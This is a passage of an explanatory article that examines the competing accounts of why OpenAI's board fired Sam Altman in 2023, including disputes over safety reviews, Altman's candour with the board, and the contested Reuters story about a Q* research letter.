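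Taylor and Summers's reply doesn't address Toner and McCauley's complaint, though "defamatory" is too strong a word for it. Toner and McCauley had complained that Altman undermined the board's *oversight* of safety protocols. Taylor and Summers denied that a safety concern had made his removal necessary. Both statements could be true, because a board can lose oversight of its company's safety procedures without believing that any product is dangerous. Kachwala's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, Reuters' account of the exchange, repeats the confusion by describing the new directors as rebutting an allegation that safety concerns had "necessitated" the firing.

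WilmerHale's list of things that did not cause the firing includes statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not statements to the board, which the directors had complained about from the start.

| Source | Quarrel over a safety decision | Wish to slow down | AI risk made honesty matter more | Safety misreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner's resignation thread, November 2023 | Not addressed | Denied | Not addressed | Not addressed |
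| Shear on X, November 2023 | Denied | Denied in effect | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Toner in the *Journal*, December 2023 | Denied | Not addressed | Implied | Not addressed |
| WilmerHale summary, March 2024 | Denied | Denied | Not addressed | Unclear |
| Toner and McCauley in *The Economist*, May 2024 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Implied | Affirmed |

In her deposition, McCauley agreed that three safety-review issues had contributed to the firing. Even if these were cases of misreporting, her testimony may conflict with WilmerHale's finding. It contradicts the finding if "product safety" includes the procedures for checking a product, but not if the term means only the risk that a product will hurt someone. Only the full report could show which meaning the firm intended.

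Toner's emphasis also changed between December 2023, when she told the *Journal* that safety was not the reason for the firing, and May 2024, when she and McCauley put safety protocols near the centre of their complaint. Their *Economist* article argued for regulating AI companies and cited the recent departure of senior safety staff from OpenAI, which gave them a reason to emphasise safety. But according to Farrow and Marantz, the memos that Sutskever sent to the outside directors before the firing already alleged that Altman had deceived executives and board members about internal safety protocols.

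### Three disputes about safety reviews

One of the cases behind that complaint dates from the winter of 2022. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that Altman told the board a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. This case fits her explanation, because the directors could be alarmed by a false report about the other two enhancements without having an opinion on whether they were dangerous.

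The release of GPT-4 in India is harder to classify. The model reached users there before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal group with Microsoft involvement, had reviewed it. TechCrunch counts the episode among the red flags that led to the firing. A director could have objected because the public was using an unreviewed model. That would be a disagreement about a particular safety decision, which Shear denied was the reason for the firing. A director could also have objected because a safeguard the directors relied on had failed, and they could no longer assume it worked.

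These objections are hard to separate in practice. Directors rely on a review group because they cannot inspect models themselves. When the company skips the review, they lose both a check on the product and a source of information. It would be odd for a director to care about the information but not the product, so the India release counts against any version of Toner's explanation in which safety played no part. It does not show that the directors wanted slower development, since a company can run its reviews on time and still release models quickly.

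Murati's testimony about a different model also concerned Altman's honesty. In a recorded deposition that jurors watched in May 2026, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No." *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing the *New Yorker*.

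Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", as Peters reports. To be safe, she sent the model through the review. Nobody skipped a safety check, so directors who cared only about outcomes would have had no complaint. But there was still the allegation that Altman had given a false account of a safety requirement to the executive responsible for the model. The conflicting accounts do not prove that he lied, since he may have misunderstood Kwon. Murati believed that he had not told her the truth, however, and Sutskever put the episode in his memo, so the directors had her side when they voted.

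Murati testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related"; she did not present it as a dispute over safety. Khaleej Times quotes her main concern as "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". TechCrunch describes her and Sutskever's complaints as being about a "conflict-averse management style", which is a kinder account of the same habit. A manager who dislikes confrontation may tell each colleague what they want to hear, but his motive makes little difference to a board that depends on his reports.

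Murati did complain about speed more than a year before the firing, but she was objecting to shifting priorities and poor focus. She did not argue that OpenAI was building dangerous systems too quickly. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which Field quotes, she wrote that OpenAI's approach in practice was to "do-everything and do it fast", and that constant panic was producing chaos. She apparently gave the document to Altman. If a complaint of this kind later reached the directors, outsiders could easily have mistaken it for a demand to slow AI down.

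### A candid chief executive who moved as fast

Would the directors still have fired Altman in November 2023 if he had released the same products on the same dates but had told them about each one beforehand, reported the safety approvals accurately, and been open about who owned the startup fund?

The firing was probably not a dispute about safety or speed. The board kept Altman for a year after the launch of ChatGPT, which did more than any other launch to speed up the industry. Most of the incidents that McCauley confirmed as reasons for the firing involved something Altman had allegedly misstated or failed to disclose. Four directors probably would not have voted to slow down, since Sutskever, whose vote the outside directors needed, had complained mainly of dishonesty.

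But Altman might not have been able to move as fast if he had been candid with the board. The directors could have told him to wait if they had known that GPT-4 was about to reach users in India without a review, and they could have held back two of the three enhancements if he had reported that the safety committee had approved only one. A board that can supervise its chief executive can also slow him down. The directors who fired Altman wanted that power even if, as Toner wrote, they had no desire to slow OpenAI's work.

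## Whether an AI breakthrough caused the firing

On 22 November 2023, the day after OpenAI announced that Altman would return, Reuters published a more dramatic explanation for the firing than the directors had given. Two unnamed people told Reuters that several staff researchers had written to the board before the firing, reportedly warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The story linked their letter to a project called Q*, pronounced "Q-star".

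The details in Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) are more modest. One source said that Q* could solve certain mathematical problems given vast computing resources. It performed only at the level of grade-school students, but this made researchers very optimistic, and some people at OpenAI thought it could be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Reuters had not seen the letter, could not verify what Q* could do, and got no response from the staff who had supposedly written the letter. The sources called the letter "one factor among a longer list of grievances" that also included concern about selling new technology before understanding the consequences.

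Progress on grade-school maths could seem alarming because the chatbots of 2023 were poorly suited to it. They wrote by predicting the next word and could answer the same question differently each time, even when only one answer was right. Palazzolo wrote in *Why OpenAI's Breakthrough Isn't a Harbinger for Humanity-Ending AGI* that Q* could solve problems it had not seen before, which was difficult for existing models. She was writing for The Information, which had published its own story about Q* that week, one she called "a tad more circumspect" than Reuters'.

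### How one factor became the cause

The exaggeration began with Reuters. According to The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI has caused a stir* (2023), Reuters reported that Murati had told employees that a letter about Q* "precipitated the board's actions". An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held Bolton, replied that Murati had told staff what the media reports were about without commenting on their accuracy. Reuters revised the story, though at least one subscriber's reprint kept "precipitated by letter" in its web address. In the revised text, a source says only that OpenAI's internal message acknowledged the project and a letter to the board.

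An early copy on Slashdot already contains the "one factor" sentence. The two claims are not quite contradictory, since a letter can be the last straw as well as one complaint among many. But other outlets mostly kept the last straw and dropped the list:

- Deare, in *Letter about AI 'breakthrough' prompted ousting of Altman*, wrote that the letter "prompted the board to oust Altman".
- Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, made it "a key factor" in the decision. Reuters had called the letter and the algorithm "key developments" *before* the firing.
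- IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q* added a motive, that the board reportedly fired Altman "to stop him from releasing this humanity-threatening AI model". Reuters had not mentioned any planned release. The article did go on to report a denial.

Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, was more careful and wrote that the advance "may have contributed".

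Musk made the claim in court three months later, in his first lawsuit against OpenAI, which was filed in a California state court and was separate from the case tried in 2026. His *Complaint* (2024) alleged that the firing was "due in part to OpenAI's breakthrough in realizing AGI". It made this allegation "on information and belief", which means that Musk believed it but could not vouch for it first-hand. The complaint relied on news reports, including Reuters' story, so it added no evidence of its own.

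### The four steps

For the breakthrough explanation to be true in the form that Reuters' sources described, four things had to happen:

1. OpenAI made an advance.
2. Researchers wrote a letter warning about it.
3. The letter reached the directors.
4. It helped to persuade them to fire Altman.

The evidence is good for the advance and gets worse from there.

### The advance

Q* almost certainly existed. When The Verge asked Altman about it after his return, he called it an "unfortunate leak" and declined to comment. The Decoder took his answer as indirect confirmation, because he could easily have dismissed a made-up story. The Information also reported on the project, using its own sources. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI's reported 'superintelligence' breakthrough is so big it nearly destroyed the company*, The Information reported that Sutskever had led the work, which used computer-generated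 data to help models solve unfamiliar problems.

OpenAI did not say how Q* worked, and outsiders tried to work out the method from its name. A* is a standard algorithm for finding a route through a maze with dead ends, and Q-learning is a way for a program to learn by trial and error which action brings the most reward. Many people guessed that Q* combined a language model with some kind of search, because a language model writes its answer piece by piece and cannot easily go back.

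In July 2024, eight months after the firing, Reuters reported that Q* had become a project named Strawberry, according to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024). The project aimed to build AI that could plan ahead, solve multi-step problems and do research independently. The researchers' optimism about Q* therefore looks reasonable, but this does not show whether the directors feared it in November 2023.

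People who believed that a breakthrough caused the firing often quoted a remark Altman made at a summit in San Francisco on 16 November, the day before the board fired him. He said that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward", most recently "in the last couple of weeks". Hetzner thought Altman might have meant Q*.

The remark supports the explanation less than it seems to. If Altman meant Q*, the advance dated from roughly the start of November, when, by Toner's account, the directors were already seriously discussing his removal. The advance might have hastened the firing, but it could hardly have given them the idea. If Altman meant something else, the remark is not evidence about Q*.

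### The letter

Reuters' two sources are the main evidence that anyone wrote a letter. Reuters also referred to "the staff who wrote the letter", which suggests that it knew their names, or thought it did. Bolton's statement disputed what Murati had confirmed but did not dispute that a letter existed. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* quotes a separate report by The Information that some staff worried about a lack of proper safeguards for selling such advanced models, but the claim that staff put their worries in a letter to the board came from Reuters.

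On the other side, AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) summarises a story in The Messenger, a short-lived news site. Two people familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger it was not clear that anyone had written the letter. No copy seems to have surfaced since. By contrast, Sutskever's memo about Altman became a court exhibit even though he sent it by disappearing email.

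Reuters' sources may have confused two documents. Sutskever sent the outside directors a secret warning before the firing, but it was about Altman's honesty. Someone who had heard only that a senior researcher had warned the board might have linked the warning to the exciting project he was working on. This is a guess, but it would explain how two people could sincerely describe a letter that nobody on the board's side recognised.

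At least one other letter added to the confusion during the crisis. It was unsigned, supposedly came from OpenAI staff, and appeared briefly on the code-sharing site GitHub. It accused Altman and Brockman of "deceit and manipulation", and Musk posted a link to it. Platformer reported that the board had never received that letter either.

### Whether the letter arrived

Soon after Reuters' story, a person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough. Platformer reported the same the following Monday, and two sources told The Messenger the same that Thursday. However, The Star's *Microsoft president says no chance of super-intelligent AI soon* (2023), a Reuters story from the same Thursday, repeats that the warning was one factor in the firing.

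All of these sources are anonymous, and the same person may have spoken to more than one outlet, so the number of sources matters less than what each was in a position to know. People close to the directors should know whether the directors received a letter, while an employee might know only that colleagues had written one.

The directors also had little reason to hide such a letter. Staff and investors had spent days demanding an explanation for the firing, and a warning from frightened researchers would have been a much better explanation than a complaint about candour. The directors could have mentioned the letter without describing the technology. Their allies may have denied it later to keep the board from looking as though it had panicked, but the directors probably never received it.

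But the directors could have heard about Q* without a letter. Platformer's heading says only that the board received no "formal communication" about it, so someone may have told them informally. If The Information was right that Sutskever led the research, one of the four people who voted to fire Altman already knew about Q* in detail. Showing that the board never received a letter therefore does not rule out every version of the breakthrough explanation.

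### Whether it moved the directors

The Verge's source said that OpenAI's research progress played no part in the firing. An OpenAI spokesperson also denied that researchers' concerns had prompted the board's actions. BGR reports that Murati, in the interview where Altman complained about the leak, said the events had nothing to do with AI safety.

BBC's *OpenAI chaos not about AI safety, says Microsoft boss* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the firing "wasn't fundamentally about a concern like that" when asked whether a dangerous discovery had contributed. His opinion is weak evidence because he was not on the board and Microsoft had billions of dollars in a company that Reuters had just connected with a threat to humanity. He also told reporters that there was "absolutely no probability" of AGI within a year. Even if that prediction was right, Q* could still have frightened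 the directors.

The WilmerHale review is better evidence, since it found that neither product safety nor the pace of development had prompted the decision.

Toner's resignation thread came a week after Reuters' story and mentioned "speculation" without naming Q*. Her denial that the directors wanted to slow OpenAI's work is enough to rule out the popular account that they fired Altman for that purpose because Q* frightened them. It leaves open whether the project existed, whether anyone wrote a letter and whether a director read it.

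The thread is also compatible with a milder version, in which Q* made the directors less willing to tolerate a chief executive they already distrusted. They could have thought that OpenAI was close to something important and that Altman was the wrong person to be in charge of it, without wanting to slow the research. Q* would then have affected the timing of the firing more than the reason for it.

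### An advance that Altman hid

The breakthrough could also have been part of the oversight problem. If Altman had kept Q* from the outside directors, they would have had a serious complaint about supervision, whatever they thought of the technology. According to Musk's *Complaint*, Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and the board decided when OpenAI had reached it. Directors who did not know about a major advance could not make that decision properly.

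No direct evidence supports the idea, though it is plausible because the outside directors had not known about the launch of ChatGPT. Sutskever was discussing Altman's conduct with the three outside directors that autumn and could have told them about Q* himself. Altman also hinted at a recent advance in front of an audience of world leaders, so it seems unlikely that he was trying to keep it secret.

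Toner's later accounts also make a breakthrough a less likely cause of the firing. A hidden breakthrough would have been a far better example of Altman's secrecy than the startup fund, but she did not give that example in her podcast interview. She may have had to keep OpenAI's research confidential, but she could have left out the details and still said that Altman had concealed an important research result.

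### What the court record leaves out

In her deposition, Toner did not list Q* among the reasons for the firing, and it is not among the six incidents that McCauley agreed had contributed. The sections of Sutskever's memo that lawyers discussed with him concern Altman's conduct rather than Q*, as do the allegations from his memos that Farrow and Marantz reported in April 2026.

McCauley came closest to hinting that a breakthrough played a part. She testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was really overseeing the business at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher", The Mendocino Voice reports. She could have had Q* in mind, but anyone at OpenAI in 2023 expected more powerful models, and the reason she gave for acting was the directors' "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

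Any of these lists may be incomplete, and only part of Sutskever's deposition is public. Confidentiality orders can also keep unreleased research out of a public transcript.

Still, Musk's lawyers had good reason to look for the letter. Musk had alleged in 2024 that a breakthrough contributed to the firing, and a warning from OpenAI's own researchers would have supported his argument that the company had abandoned its mission. Coverage of the trial does not seem to mention such a letter, which is fairly good evidence that his lawyers never found one. It is weaker evidence that the directors never talked about Q*, because a conversation would not have left a record.
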